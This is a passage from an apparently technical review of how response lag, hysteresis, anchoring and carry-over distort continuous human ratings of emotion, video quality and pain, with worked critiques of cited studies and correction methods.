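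A comparison of pain and loudness suggests that feelings take time to build up. In *Ultralow-frequency neural entrainment to pain* (Guo, Bufacchi and colleagues, 2020), 30 people continuously rated painful heat on the hand and, in other trials, the loudness of a tone. Both the heat and the tone rose and fell once every ten seconds, for three cycles. In every cycle, the delay between the peak of the stimulus and the peak of the rating was longer for pain than for loudness. The same people rated both, so slow hand movements cannot easily explain the difference. The pain itself probably lagged behind the temperature of the skin, though people may also take longer to judge pain than loudness. Pain ratings were also later in the second and third cycles than in the first, so shifting all the ratings by the same amount would not align them with the heat, even in a 30-second recording.

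Whether to remove this part of the lag depends on what the trace is for. A researcher who wants to know what a patient felt at each moment should leave it in, because removing it would place the pain before the patient felt it. If the trace is meant to show which event caused the pain, the build-up should be removed with the rest of the delay. It should also be removed when somebody rates the actions of a robot arm.

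The lag can also disappear when people can predict an event. Guo and colleagues contrast their ratings with experiments in which people tap along to a musical beat. The taps coincide with the beat or come slightly before it, because listeners know when to expect it. Rating the emotion in music takes more judgment than tapping, but a listener who knows that a loud passage is coming can prepare to move the dial.

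In *Annotation and Processing of Continuous Emotional Attributes*, Metallinou and Narayanan asked raters to watch each video of a theatrical improvisation several times before rating it, so that they would already have a clear idea of its emotional content. They also changed the software so that raters could concentrate on one dimension at a time. Both steps probably shorten the judging stage, but Metallinou and Narayanan did not measure the time saved. However, a rater who remembers an outburst may start moving the control before it happens, and a standard three-second correction would then make the timing worse.

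### Calibration with known events

Researchers can measure a rater's lag more directly by including events whose timing they already know, as Metallinou and Narayanan suggested. Vargas-Quiros and colleagues did this with laughter. They mixed the same six calibration clips into every rater's set and marked exactly when each laugh in those clips began and ended. They then calculated each rater's average delay on these clips and shifted that rater's other labels by that amount.

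Laughter needs this kind of precision because the average laugh in their recordings lasted only 1.14 seconds. If a rater presses and releases the key L seconds late for a laugh of D seconds, the real laugh and the labelled one overlap for D − L seconds, and together they cover D + L seconds. A delay of half a second therefore reduces the overlap to

(1.14 − 0.5) / (1.14 + 0.5) = 0.39

of the total. For a feeling that lasts a minute, the same delay would hardly matter.

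Calibration clips can be used to estimate a rater's delay without assuming which facial features influence the rater. But six clips give only a rough average, and the raters worked under three conditions, with sound only, picture only or both. Laughter was harder to recognize without sound, so a rater's delay may have been longer with picture only, and a single average across all three conditions would not show this.

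### From one shift to a learned alignment

The simplest correction moves every trace earlier by the same number of seconds. Khorram, McInnis and Mower Provost (2019), in *Jointly Aligning and Predicting Continuous Emotion Annotations*, looked for the best shift in two databases of video conversations, one in French and one in German. They trained a small neural network to predict the ratings from the speaker's voice, repeating the training with shifts from 0 to 6 seconds. Arousal predictions improved up to a shift of 2.4 seconds and valence predictions up to 2 seconds, though shifts of up to 3.2 seconds worked about as well for valence. They also cite Huang and colleagues, who found that four seconds was best for arousal and two for valence.

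Using a separate shift for each rater can correct for someone like rater 4. Researchers may estimate these shifts from facial features or calibration clips, or move the raters' traces until they correlate as strongly as possible with one another. Matching the traces this way removes only the differences between raters. If one rater is two seconds late and another is five, moving the second trace by three seconds aligns the two but leaves both two seconds late. Mariooryad and Busso therefore matched the raters first and then used facial features to estimate the remaining shared delay. Their matching step could move a trace by at most one second, which is far too little for rater 4.

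Time warping lets the shift change during a recording. An algorithm pairs moments in one trace, a, with moments in another, b. It keeps both traces in order but may stretch some passages and compress others. Dynamic time warping, the standard version, chooses the pairs (i, j) that minimize the total difference,

Σ (a_i − b_j)².

Warping can align the trace of a rater who is two seconds late for one event and five seconds late for the next, but it can also remove real disagreement. If one rater thinks a conversation turned hostile at an insult and another thinks it turned hostile six seconds later, at the reply, warping may line up the drops in their ratings as if both were responding to the same remark. Limiting how far the algorithm may stretch a trace reduces this risk, but also limits the delays it can correct.

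Raters also try to catch up, which changes the timing of their ratings again. Nirjhar and Chaspari call this change an adjustment shift in *Modeling Gold Standard Moment-to-Moment Ratings of Perception of Stress from Audio Recordings*. They had four people rate stress in 339 recordings of public speaking, then combined the traces using a statistical model that allows for both the reaction delay and the adjustment shift. A computer could predict the combined trace from the speaker's voice more reliably than it could predict traces combined by conventional methods.

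Neural networks can learn the delays while they learn to predict the ratings. The network that Khorram and colleagues designed produces several predictions from the voice, gives each one its own delay, and takes a weighted average:

y(t) = Σ w_m(t) · F_m(t − τ_m).

F_m is one of the predictions and τ_m is its delay. The weights w_m(t) also depend on the voice and add up to one at every moment, so the network can use a short delay for one kind of sound and a long delay for another. When Khorram and colleagues allowed only one delay and started it anywhere from 0 to 20 seconds, between 45% and 80% of training runs ended with a delay of 1.5 to 3.5 seconds, depending on the database and the dimension. The other runs probably got stuck at a poor value.

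The network needed at least 8 delays for arousal and 16 for valence to nearly reach its best performance, and Khorram and colleagues conclude that one delay is not enough. The experiment does not quite establish this, because each extra delay also added a prediction, which made the network more flexible in other ways. A fairer comparison would keep all the predictions but make them share one delay. The results for laughter are more direct evidence that delays vary. Across all the German recordings, the network improved as its maximum allowed delay was raised to 7.5 seconds. For the parts with laughter, accuracy fell considerably once delays could exceed 2.5 seconds for arousal or 1.5 for valence. Raters apparently respond faster to a laugh than to most other things in a conversation.

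In *Dynamic Time-Alignment of Dimensional Annotations of Emotion Using Recurrent Neural Networks*, Alisamir, Ringeval and Portet (2022) use a neural network to correct each rater's trace, while a simple linear model tries to predict the corrected traces from the sound. They train the two together, with a penalty for corrections that change the overall shape of a trace. In the French recordings, the correlation between the combined trace and a basic measurement of the sound rose from 0.221 to 0.484 for arousal, and from 0.069 to 0.283 for valence.

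These gains are hard to interpret because the training favours traces that the sound can predict. The editing network could raise the correlation by correcting delays, or by removing opinions that raters had formed from the speaker's face. Alisamir and colleagues also report much better predictions of emotion, but they score those predictions against the edited traces. Agreement between raters, which the training did not directly target, improved less consistently. On a scale where 1 is perfect, agreement in the French recordings rose from 0.48 to 0.53 for arousal and stayed at 0.51 for valence. In Hungarian recordings, where raters had agreed least before editing, it fell from 0.11 to 0.05 for arousal and from 0.21 to 0.14 for valence.

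### How well a constant shift does

Vargas-Quiros and colleagues cite Mariooryad and Busso for the claim that a constant shift usually works as well as a more elaborate correction. The evidence comes from a test in which Mariooryad and Busso averaged the ratings over each of 1,049 speaking turns, sorted the turns into two, three or four classes, and trained a program to predict the class from the face or the voice. With two classes of valence, predictions from the face were 67.5% accurate without a correction and 72.4% accurate with a fixed shift of two seconds. Accuracy was 70.8% with the lag estimated for all raters together and 71.4% with separate lags for each rater.

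That is one of nine tasks, since they used two, three and four classes for arousal, for valence and for both together. Averaging their results over all nine gives a steadier comparison:

| Correction | Average accuracy from the face (%) | Average accuracy from the voice (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.1 | 45.0 |
| Fixed shift of 1 second | 50.2 | 45.9 |
| Fixed shift of 2 seconds | 51.8 | 46.5 |
| Fixed shift of 3 seconds | 51.5 | 47.5 |
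| One estimated lag for all raters | 52.3 | 47.1 |
| An estimated lag for each rater | 51.9 | 48.2 |
| Raters matched first, then one estimated lag | 52.0 | 47.6 |

A fixed shift of three seconds gives about four fifths of the largest gain in each column. Mariooryad and Busso found no significant differences between the corrections, so the claim holds for these recordings. However, the accuracies depend on more than timing, because shifting the ratings changes the label of each turn, and they had to form the classes again for every correction. Higher accuracy means that the labels fit the face or voice better, which could be partly because the new classes are easier to tell apart.

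The test is also easy for a constant shift because it uses averages over whole turns, and because emotion ratings change so slowly that a timing error of a second does little harm. Khorram and colleagues found that removing everything faster than one cycle every two seconds from the ratings in their databases reduced agreement with the originals by less than 1%. For arousal, a network limited to cycles of eight seconds or longer predicted the ratings about as well as one without this limit.

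Faster changes suffer much more. Suppose many raters follow a feeling that rises and falls smoothly every P seconds, and a researcher has removed their average lag but not the differences between them. If their individual lags have a normal distribution with standard deviation s, the rise and fall of their average trace shrinks to a fraction

exp[−½ (2πs / P)²]

of its true size. With s = 1.5 seconds, which is close to the spread between raters in the five timed events, 89% of a 20-second cycle survives but only 17% of a five-second cycle. A constant shift can therefore put the mood of a scene in roughly the right place and still blur a single laugh or gesture almost completely.

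A single rater avoids the blurring caused by differences between raters, but that person's lag still varies from event to event. For arousal, the standard deviation of 1.73 seconds is long enough for the robot arm to take about 17 actions.

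## Hysteresis in ratings

With hysteresis, the level at which a rating settles depends on where it started, so it may never reach the right level, even if the scene stops changing. A rating that is only late would still get there. Suppose someone rates the brightness of a grey square as it brightens from 0 to 100 and then darkens again. At a brightness of 50, the slider might read 40 on the way up and 60 on the way down. Plotted against brightness, the ratings form a loop, with a lower path on the way up and a higher one on the way down. If the rating depended only on the current brightness, the two paths would be the same.

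Perception can show hysteresis near the limit of what people can detect. *Hysteresis as an Implicit Prior in Tactile Spatial Decision Making* explains that people notice a stimulus growing from nothing only once it is fairly strong, but continue to notice one fading from a clear level until it drops below that strength. In *The stabilization of visibility for sequentially presented, low-contrast objects*, people watched faint objects whose contrast changed in small steps. They were more likely to see an object at a given contrast if the contrast had fallen to that level than if it had risen to it.

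### Delay draws a loop too

A loop in the plot does not prove hysteresis. If the brightness rises and falls smoothly once every P seconds, and a rater copies it perfectly but L seconds late, the upward and downward ratings at a brightness of 50 differ by

gap = 100 · sin(2πL/P).

With a 3-second delay, the gap is 81 points for a 20-second cycle, 9 points for a 200-second cycle, and 1 point for a 2,000-second cycle (about half an hour).

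A second rater, by contrast, reacts instantly but ignores small errors. This rater moves the slider only when it is more than 10 points off, and then only far enough to bring the error back to 10. The slider therefore reads 10 points too low as the brightness rises and 10 points too high as it falls, except for a short period after each change of direction, when it stays still. The gap between the rising and falling readings at the same brightness is 20 points, however slowly the brightness changes.

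A researcher can distinguish delay from hysteresis by repeating the same rise and fall more slowly. A loop caused by delay shrinks towards nothing, while one caused by hysteresis remains. If a rater has both faults, the loop shrinks at first and then levels off. Testing at a single speed is not enough, because shifting the trace earlier in time narrows either kind of loop, and the researcher may conclude from this that delay was the only problem.

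Researchers who study ratings often use "hysteresis" more loosely, for any influence of the recent past on the current rating. Much of this influence fades within seconds, so it would disappear if the stimulus changed slowly enough. It can still distort a trace badly, because films, conversations and robot arms can change before it fades.

### Quick to mark down, slow to forgive

Video streaming companies want software that predicts how good a damaged or heavily compressed picture will look to viewers. In *Temporal Hysteresis Model of Time Varying Subjective Video Quality*, Seshadrinathan and Bovik (2011) showed 38 people 150 damaged versions of ten videos, nearly all 10 seconds long, and kept the data from 32 of the viewers. Viewers moved a slider between "Bad" and "Excellent" during each video and gave one overall score at the end. Slider ratings fell sharply when the picture got worse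 but recovered much less readily when it improved. Seshadrinathan and Bovik attributed this to viewers' memory of the bad passage and called the effect hysteresis.

They then built the effect into software that already gave each moment of a video a quality score, g(t). Their model has four steps:

1. Take the lowest score of the previous two seconds as the memory, x(t).
2. Sort the scores of the next two seconds from worst to best, and average them with weights that follow the falling half of a bell curve. About 95% of the weight goes to the worst third. Call the result y(t).
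3. Combine the two: g′(t) = 0.8 · y(t) + 0.2 · x(t).
4. Average g′(t) over the whole video to predict the viewers' overall score.

(The printed formula for the first step takes the minimum of x instead of g. That would freeze the memory at its first value, so it is presumably a slip; the accompanying text describes the version given here.)

The model improved the predictions of every quality measure tested. The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and actual overall scores, where 1 means the software ranked the videos in the same order as the viewers.

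| Quality measure | Plain average over time | With the four-step model |
|---|---|---|
| PSNR (size of the pixel errors) | 0.606 | 0.626 |
| SSIM (similarity of structure) | 0.697 | 0.733 |
| Spatial MOVIE | 0.727 | 0.801 |
| Temporal MOVIE (follows motion) | 0.806 | 0.815 |
| MOVIE (both parts) | 0.789 | 0.839 |

These gains, however, are weak evidence of hysteresis. Take a video with a steady score of 80 that drops to 30 for one second. For two seconds after the drop, the memory term lowers the model's score to 0.8 · 80 + 0.2 · 30 = 70. But one second before the drop, when viewers haven't yet seen it, the score is already about 0.8 · 30 + 0.2 · 80 = 40. The last step averages all these scores, so the model would predict almost the same overall score if the video ran backwards. Hysteresis is a dependence on order, so a prediction that hardly changes when the order is reversed is a poor test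 of it. Seshadrinathan and Bovik also report similar results for any weight on y(t) above 0.5, so the memory term probably contributes little. The gains do support the idea that bad moments count for more than good ones.

The slider traces are better evidence, but the paper illustrates the slow recovery with only two videos and compares it with software scores that may recover too fast.

Viewers' ratings may stay low after video quality improves because of what they see, how they judge it or how they move the rating control. Rehman and Wang (2013), in *Perceptual Experience of Time-Varying Video Quality*, removed the last of these by having 30 students give each video a single score from 0 to 10. They avoided a slider partly because its delay varies between people and with how stiff the slider is. Each video joined one, two or three five-second scenes of high, medium or low quality. They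 still found that a large drop in quality between scenes lowered the score more than an equally large improvement raised it.

That could mean that bad scenes weigh more, whatever their order. Rehman and Wang tried a formula that gave them more weight, and for two-scene videos its rank correlation with the actual scores was 0.845, barely above the 0.839 for a plain average. A model that treated falls and rises differently reached 0.890. (These are Kendall correlations, which run lower than the kind in the table above.) Rehman and Wang designed that model after studying the same scores, which gave it an advantage, but the comparison still suggests that order matters even without a slider, and so that at least part of the asymmetry lies in how people judge quality. The scores can't show whether people also see a worse picture after a bad scene, because viewers gave each score after the video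 had ended.

### A filter between two curves

Ten-second videos can reveal little about long-lasting effects of earlier quality on ratings. *Modeling the Time-varying Subjective Quality of HTTP Video Streams with Rate Adaptations* (Chen, Choi and colleagues, 2013) used 15 five-minute videos whose quality jumped to a new level every 4 to 10 seconds. Twenty-five people rated each video with a slider. In one video, the picture was about equally good at 29 and 85 seconds, but viewers rated it lower at 29 seconds. Quality had been around 40 in the eight or nine seconds before that moment, compared with around 65 before the later one.

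To describe this, Chen and colleagues used a Hammerstein–Wiener model, which consists of a curve, a filter and another curve. The first curve converts the software's quality score for each second, q(t), into an effective quality, u(t). It is steep at low quality and flattens out at high quality, so a change from 30 to 40 has more effect than one from 60 to 70. The filter then mixes the present with the past:

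v(t) = b₀u(t) + b₁u(t−1) + … + b₁₂u(t−12) + f₁v(t−1) + … + f₁₂v(t−12).

The b terms carry the effective quality of the last 12 seconds. The f terms feed the filter's own earlier outputs back into it, so an event can have some influence for more than 12 seconds. A computer fits all these weights to the ratings. The second curve converts v(t) into a predicted rating. This curve is nearly straight, and replacing it with a straight line lowered the correlation with the actual ratings only from 0.885 to 0.879.

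The model missed the average rating badly (by more than twice its confidence interval) in 8% of seconds. Averaging the software's scores over the previous 12 seconds missed badly in 22% of seconds and had a correlation of 0.70. Chen and colleagues also fitted the model to ten of the videos and tested it on the other five, repeating this until they had tested it on all fifteen. It missed badly in 5% to 14% of seconds, depending on which five videos they left out.

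The fitted weights show that a change in quality affects the rating most two seconds later, which fits the response lags people show elsewhere, and has almost no effect after 15 seconds. These figures are approximate. Using the same recordings, Bampis and Bovik (2017) found in *An Augmented Autoregressive Approach to HTTP Video Stream Quality Prediction* that Hammerstein–Wiener models could give unstable results. They also cut bad misses to about 3.4% by giving a set of neural networks three quality measures instead of one and averaging their predictions. Some of the original model's misses therefore came from how the software measured picture quality, not from the viewers' memory.

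Chen and colleagues attribute the 15 seconds to hysteresis, but their model would fail the slow-change test. A filter of this type settles at one value for each constant input, so if quality drifted up and down over an hour, the predicted loop would almost disappear. Apart from the effect of the slight bend in the second curve, the model also predicts mirror-image rating movements for a fall from 60 to 40 and a rise from 40 to 60. It still fits well, which suggests that much of the apparently harsher response to drops comes from the first curve, because a drop that ends in poor quality covers the steep part.

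Viewers may have been following their instructions when they let earlier picture quality affect their ratings. They were asked how satisfied they were with their viewing experience "up to and including the current moment". Taken literally, this means lowering the rating for damage that appeared ten seconds ago. Ratings given this way would be a poor record of how the picture looked at each moment, and a worse record of which of a robot arm's actions deserved credit. Asking raters only about what is happening now might shorten the period that influences each rating, and would be easy to try.

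### Heat, pain and sudden relief

Pain researchers can control the stimulus to a fraction of a degree. In *Predictive Dynamics of Human Pain Perception* (2012), Cecchi, Huang and colleagues heated a patch of skin on the arms of twelve people, who rated the pain continuously with a finger-span sensor. In the simpler test, the temperature rose from 35 °C to 45, 47 or 49 °C for 10 to 40 seconds at a time. In the more complex test, it also stepped between 47 and 48 °C.

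Cecchi and colleagues described the ratings with a differential equation,

p″ = a · F(T) − b · p′ + c · (T′ − λ) · p.

Here p is the pain rating and T is the temperature. One dash means a quantity's rate of change, and two dashes mean its acceleration. F(T) is the number of degrees by which T exceeds the person's pain threshold, or zero if T is below it. The threshold and the constants a, b, c and λ differ between people. The rating can't go below zero.

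The first term pushes the rating up while the heat is above the threshold. The second damps oscillations in the rating. In the third, the part with λ pulls the rating back towards zero like a spring, and the part with T′ responds to changes in temperature. T′ is multiplied by p, so its effect depends on the current level of pain. When the skin heats up from a painless temperature, p is close to zero and the T′ part adds almost nothing. It pulls the rating down hard when the skin cools equally fast during strong pain, so ratings fall faster than they rise.

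At a constant temperature above the threshold, everything eventually stops moving, and the equation gives

p = a · F(T) / (cλ).

Each temperature has only one such value, so very slow heating and cooling would trace the same line. The equation describes a delay that depends on direction and on the current level of pain, but no lasting hysteresis.

The equation's predictions had an average correlation above 0.9 with people's ratings. It fit better than a simpler equation, with one time constant for both rising and falling, in 22 of 24 comparisons. The simpler equation predicted slower relief than people reported. The two equations did not differ significantly in predicting how fast ratings changed from moment to moment. Predictions were also less accurate when the pattern of heat was new. Constants fitted to the simple test predicted ratings in the complex test with a correlation of 0.68,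 compared with 0.93 for constants fitted to the complex test itself.

The equation also produces offset analgesia, the best-known case in which a pain rating depends on what came before. Researchers usually hold the skin at a painful temperature, raise it by a degree or two for several seconds, and then return to the first temperature. The rating falls well below its earlier level, although the heat is the same. In the equation, the sudden cooling comes while p is high and lowers the rating too far, after which the rating climbs back. Beck, Gnanasampanthan and colleagues (2019), in *No temporal contrast enhancement of simple decreases in noxious heat*, trace the effect to an experiment by Grill and Coghill in which a drop of 1 °C relieved as much pain as a drop of 15 °C.

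*The impact of tetrahydrocannabinol on central pain modulation in chronic pain* describes a common index of offset analgesia, the fall from the highest rating during the hotter phase to the lowest in the ten seconds after it, as a percentage of the highest. If a rater goes from 60 to 75 and back to exactly 60, there is no offset analgesia, yet the index is (75 − 60)/75, or 20%. Comparing the ratings before and after the hotter phase avoids this problem, but the pain may also change because the skin has been hot for longer. A control trial at constant heat accounts for this.

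Offset analgesia could in principle result from how people use the slider. They might overshoot when they pull it back, or exaggerate a change because they have just noticed it. Ishikawa, Osumi and Izawa (2025), in *Bayesian attenuation of offset analgesia filters out random disturbances in noxious stimuli*, make the overshoot an unlikely explanation. Their 22 participants rated their pain at four moments, each signalled by a beep, using a new scale each time instead of moving one slider continuously. On each scale, 50 stood for the pain of the first 45 °C phase. After the temperature rose to 47 °C and returned to 45 °C, the ratings averaged about 32 over the next 15 seconds. Participants could still have exaggerated the contrast, since the scales were stacked on the same screen. But the effect does not depend on continuous hand movement, so it is probably largely a change in the pain people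 feel, and an accurate recording should show it.

Ishikawa and colleagues also tested the differential equation with unsteady heat. In some trials, the temperature after the drop jittered between 44 and 46 °C three times a second, with the same average as before. The ratings then returned towards 50 faster. Two different patterns of jitter had about the same effect, but the equation predicted different ratings for each. A model in which the brain constantly revises its expectation of pain, and gives less weight to the incoming signal when it is noisy, fitted better. The lack of a significant difference between the two patterns does not prove that their effects were the same, but results from a second group of 22 people, tested with another pattern, also favoured this model. The equation may therefore be wrong about why ratings change, even though it describes ratings of steady heat well.

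### When the path makes no difference

Beck and colleagues looked for a simpler effect of earlier heat, without the initial step up. They used a laser to heat a spot on the hand for six seconds. The temperature stayed at 46 °C, stayed at 47 °C, or changed from one to the other halfway through. A tone sounded one second before the end. Afterwards, 16 people rated how much pain they had felt at the tone, on a scale from 0 to 10.

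Ratings depended on the final temperature, averaging 4.3 for stimuli that ended at 46 °C and 5.5 for those that ended at 47 °C. Whether the temperature had changed on the way had no significant effect, and the ratings showed no sign of the loop that hysteresis would produce. Beck and colleagues had chosen the number of participants to detect a fairly large effect, so they could have missed a small one.

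This is compatible with the findings on offset analgesia, since the laser gave only three seconds of heat before the drop, while the usual procedure gives at least ten. It shows that a single drop in painful heat after a short exposure is not enough to produce the effect. It does not show whether rating continuously makes ratings depend on the past in a way that separate ratings don't. Giving the same people the same heat twice, once with a dial and once with a single rating at the end, would answer that.

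In another part of the study, people had to tell which of two stimuli contained a change in temperature. Starting from 45 °C, they needed a rise of 1.6 °C but a fall of 3.0 °C, as if they were less sensitive to cooling. When the falls started from 47 °C instead, so that both tasks covered roughly the same temperatures, the changes needed were 1.3 and 1.7 °C and no longer differed significantly. Beck and colleagues suggest that this is because pain grows more steeply at higher temperatures. As with the first curve in the video model, a curved relationship between temperature and pain can be mistaken for a difference in sensitivity to rises and falls. Comparing rises and falls over the same range guards against that mistake.

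### What uneven speeds do to an average

If ratings fall faster than they rise, the error does not cancel out over time. Suppose the quality a rater is judging alternates between +1 and −1 every 10 seconds, so its true average is 0. The rating moves towards the current value with a time constant of 4 seconds when it rises and 1 second when it falls.

During each good spell, the rating climbs from −1 and gets only as far as 0.84 before the spell ends. Its average over those 10 seconds is

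1 − 2 · (4/10) · (1 − e^(−10/4)) = 0.27.

During each bad spell, it drops almost all the way to −1 within a few seconds, and averages

−1 + 1.84 · (1/10) = −0.82.

The average of the whole trace is about −0.28, halfway between these. With equal time constants it would be exactly 0, because the excess from falling late would cancel the shortfall from rising late.

The error grows as events change faster. The average is −0.05 if each spell lasts a minute and −0.59 if each lasts a second, and it approaches −0.6 for still faster changes. A busy scene therefore gets a lower average rating than a calm one with the same share of good and bad moments, and an agent trained on such ratings could learn to avoid variety needlessly. Shifting the trace earlier does not help, because moving a series in time does not change its average. Adding raters does not help either if they share the same habit.

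Video ratings and pain ratings both tend to fall faster than they rise, but a low number means a bad picture in one case and little pain in the other. Recorded ratings would therefore make intermittently damaged video look worse than it was on average, but make intermittent heat look less painful than it was. So this asymmetry doesn't show that people generally respond faster to bad news.

When the time constants are known, a researcher can work backwards from the trace d(t) to the value the rater was responding to:

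e(t) = d(t) + τ · d′(t),

with τ = 4 seconds while the rating rises and 1 second while it falls. In the example, this recovers the alternation between +1 and −1 exactly. Real traces are less obliging. If a computer stores a reading every tenth of a second and the hand slips upwards by one point between two readings, the formula adds 4 · 1/0.1 = 40 points to the estimate. Smoothing the trace first reduces the problem, but blurs short events.

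The correction also assumes that the slow rise comes from the reporting. As with the response lag, if the pain itself builds up slowly, the rise should stay in the record of what the patient felt.

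## Anchoring to the starting point and the previous position

Anchoring is the bias of a rating toward the slider's starting or previous position. A slider has a value before the rater has judged anything. If it starts at 50 and the rater thinks the opening scene deserves a 20, the computer may record 50, 44, 33 and 25 before it records 20. The rater then makes each later rating by moving the slider from where they last left it.

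Suppose the slider shows 40 while the rater's evaluation is 30. At least four things could explain the gap:

- The rater is still moving the slider away from its starting position.
- The rater has noticed the gap but doesn't think ten points are worth a movement.
- The rater is comparing the scene with the previous one, which they rated 45, and has adjusted too little.
- The rater now uses 40 for a feeling they would have rated 30 last week.

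Cutting off the first few seconds of a trace removes the error from a slow start but leaves the others in place.

### Leaving the starting position

In *Combining Experiences Over Time*, Ariely had 40 people place a finger in a vice behind a curtain. An experimenter tightened it until it just began to hurt. Over the next 10, 20 or 40 seconds, the pressure stayed the same, rose, fell, rose and then fell, or fell and then rose. In half of the trials, people also tracked their pain on a scale from 0 to 100 with the arrow keys. Each press moved the cursor 5 points, and the cursor always started at 50, so reporting a 20 took six presses.

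The average ratings took a few seconds to reach the right level in every pattern, and Ariely left the first four seconds out of all later analyses. He attributed the delay to slow reporting rather than slow pain, arguing that it appeared even when the pressure was falling. But the falling patterns began at high pressure, so pain that built up slowly could have produced the same climb from 50. The trials that began at low pressure are more convincing evidence of slow reporting, because ratings there started too high and came down, whereas a slow build-up of pain would have made early ratings too low.

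The time the cursor takes to reach the intended rating distorts the average more in short trials. If the cursor moves steadily from 50 to an intended rating of 20 in four seconds, it is on average 15 points too high during that time. This raises the average of a 10-second trial by 15 · 4/10 = 6 points, but that of a 40-second trial by only 1.5. A researcher who compared the two averages would wrongly conclude that the shorter trial hurt more.

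Slanina, Kratochvíl and colleagues (2012), in *Analysis of Temporal Effects in Quality Assessment of High Definition Video*, measured how long ratings take to settle when the slider starts from the previous rating. Fifteen students rated video clips of 6 to 13 seconds, with eight seconds of grey screen between them. When a clip looked better than the one before, the average rating stayed put for about one second and then climbed for five. When a clip looked worse, the rating stayed put for one second and then fell for about six. (Seshadrinathan and Bovik found the opposite, a faster fall than rise, but a one-second difference among so few viewers and clips is weak evidence either way.)

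The average rating can also take longer to settle than any one student's rating. If each student took one second to move the slider, but their start times were spread over four seconds, the average would climb for five seconds.

Continuous ratings of a piece of music become meaningful only after a delay, which researchers call the initial orientation time. In *Developing a benchmark for emotional analysis of music* (2017), Aljanaki, Yang and Soleymani cite one study that found a median delay of 8 seconds for valence and 12 for arousal, and another in which listeners took 8.31 seconds on average to begin rating. In their own recordings, raters began to agree around the 13th second. They therefore removed the first 15 seconds of every trace. Most of their excerpts were 45 seconds long, so this removed a third of the ratings for each of those.

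People can recognize an emotion in music in less than 13 seconds. Bigand reports in *The time course of emotional responses to music* that less than one second can be enough for an emotional response. Bachorik cautions in *Emotion in Motion* that quick classification may not represent the experience of music, which listeners have to follow and evaluate as it unfolds. A listener may recognize a sad chord immediately but need more time to judge whether the whole piece is sad.

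In 2015, Aljanaki and colleagues had people listen to each song before rating it, but the delay was about as long as in 2013. This suggests that waiting to hear more of the song doesn't fully explain the delay. However, they had also switched from excerpts to complete songs, whose openings may reveal less. Their measure of agreement is ambiguous too, because it depends on how much ratings differ between songs. If the cursor starts in the same place for every song, measured agreement can be low until people have moved it. Some of the 13-second delay may therefore come from slow movement rather than slow judgement.

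### Movements too small to bother with

If a slider starts at 50 and the scene deserves a 57, a rater who ignores small errors may never move it, and the error lasts for the whole scene. When every trace starts at 50, such errors pull ratings towards the midpoint. Cloos and colleagues cite evidence that starting a slider at the midpoint may split people's answers into separate clusters. This could happen if some people leave a nearly correct slider alone while others move it far from the middle.

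There is little direct evidence about small movements in continuous ratings. When successive video clips had similar quality, Slanina and colleagues found no trend in the average rating. Viewers may have been reluctant to move the slider, it may already have been in the right place, or small movements in opposite directions may have cancelled out in the average. The equipment can also impose a minimum movement. In Ariely's experiment, each key press changed the rating by five points, so nobody could report a change of two.

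Researchers could measure a rater's reluctance to move by adapting the moving bar that Geha's patients copied with their fingers. They would move the bar slowly in one direction and record how far it travels before the rater's hand follows. That distance would probably be a lower limit for ratings of feelings, because people can see an error on a screen more easily than they can notice one in a rating of their own feelings.

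### A cue that draws the rating

In *Spatiotemporal integration of contextual and sensory information within the cortical hierarchy*, Gim, Hong and colleagues (2024) used a semicircular scale on which every rating is equally far from the start. The rater uses a joystick to move a cursor outwards from the semicircle's centre. Only the cursor's angle counts, from 0° for the lowest rating to 180° for the highest.

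In most conditions, participants first saw 25 dots on the edge of the semicircle. The researchers told them that the dots were other people's ratings of the heat they were about to feel. The researchers had actually placed the dots at random, clustered around 22% or 77% of the way along the scale. A device then heated the skin for 12.5 seconds at one of five temperatures, while the 59 participants continuously answered the question "How much pain do you predict?"

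The ratings first moved towards the dots. After about 7 seconds, when the temperature reached its plateau, they turned towards the level that matched the heat, but the dots had a larger effect than the temperature until about 9 seconds.

Participants had good reason to follow the dots, although this looks like anchoring. They were asked to predict their pain, and while the temperature was still rising, other people's ratings were useful evidence of how much it would hurt. The same shift would be more worrying if the question had been "How much does it hurt now?" The dots probably affected more than predictions, since participants who had seen high dots also gave higher ratings of their overall pain after the heat had ended.

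The semicircle may have prolonged the effect, because the same cursor movement changes the angle less the further the cursor is from the centre. A rater with the cursor at the edge must move it ten times as far to make the same change in angle as one who has gone only a tenth of the way. Raters who move towards the dots early must therefore move the cursor further when they change their minds. Gim and colleagues acknowledge this uneven sensitivity, and trained participants to attend to the angle and not the distance.

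A cue that does not appear on the scale can affect ratings. *Eye of the Beholder*, a study of a recorded Chopin étude, reports that the way a performer walks on stage affects continuous ratings of the playing that follows.

### Carry-over from the previous item

Slanina and colleagues suspected that their viewers had rated each clip relative to the one before. They compared the continuous ratings with a software measure of picture quality, which gives good pictures low scores, and found a correlation of only −0.51. When students instead rated each clip during the grey pause after it, the correlation was stronger, at −0.79.

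Slow settling could explain part of this difference. Slanina and colleagues averaged the continuous ratings from the fifth second of each clip, although they found that the slider takes six or seven seconds to settle. The shortest clip lasted only six seconds. Some of the apparent comparison with the previous clip was therefore probably due to averaging ratings while the slider was still moving to its new position.

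Martinez-Lucas, Salman and colleagues studied carry-over between separate ratings on a scale from 1 to 7 in *Affective Priming in Emotional Annotations and its Effect on Speech Emotion Recognition* (2025). Their larger collection contains 890,851 annotations of short English podcast clips, which raters heard in random order. The researchers subtracted from each rating the average that other people gave the same clip, then sorted these differences by the scores the rater had given in the previous two minutes.

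People rated a clip lower than others did after giving three or more scores that were all 1 or 2. They rated it higher after scores of 6 and 7, and their ratings differed little from others' after scores from 3 to 5. For example, valence ratings that followed two 1s and a 2 were 0.69 points too low on average. The same pattern appeared in a smaller collection in Mandarin. Martinez-Lucas and colleagues attribute it to affective priming, in which the emotion of one item changes how people perceive the next.

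The comparison does not distinguish priming from a rater's habits. Suppose a rater always scores two points lower than everyone else. Their earlier scores will often be 1s and 2s, and their next score will also be too low, even though the earlier scores did not influence it. Someone who clicks 1 without listening would produce the same pattern. Martinez-Lucas and colleagues found that the bias toward earlier scores was strongest when a clip differed most from the earlier scores, which careless clicking would also produce.

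Researchers could use the random order to separate carry-over from the rater's habits by sorting the differences by how other people had rated the preceding clips. Because chance decides which clips come before, their content is unrelated to the rater's habits, and any remaining pull would be real carry-over.

A program's success at predicting ratings does not show that they are free of this bias. Martinez-Lucas and colleagues trained a program on the whole collection and tested it on clips with different amounts of expected bias. For arousal, its predictions scored 0.75 to 0.78 on the most biased clips and 0.52 to 0.55 on the least biased, where 1 is perfect, even though raters agreed much less about the biased clips. The researchers suggest that the bias pushes ratings towards the extremes, which are easier to predict.

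### Showing people their last answer

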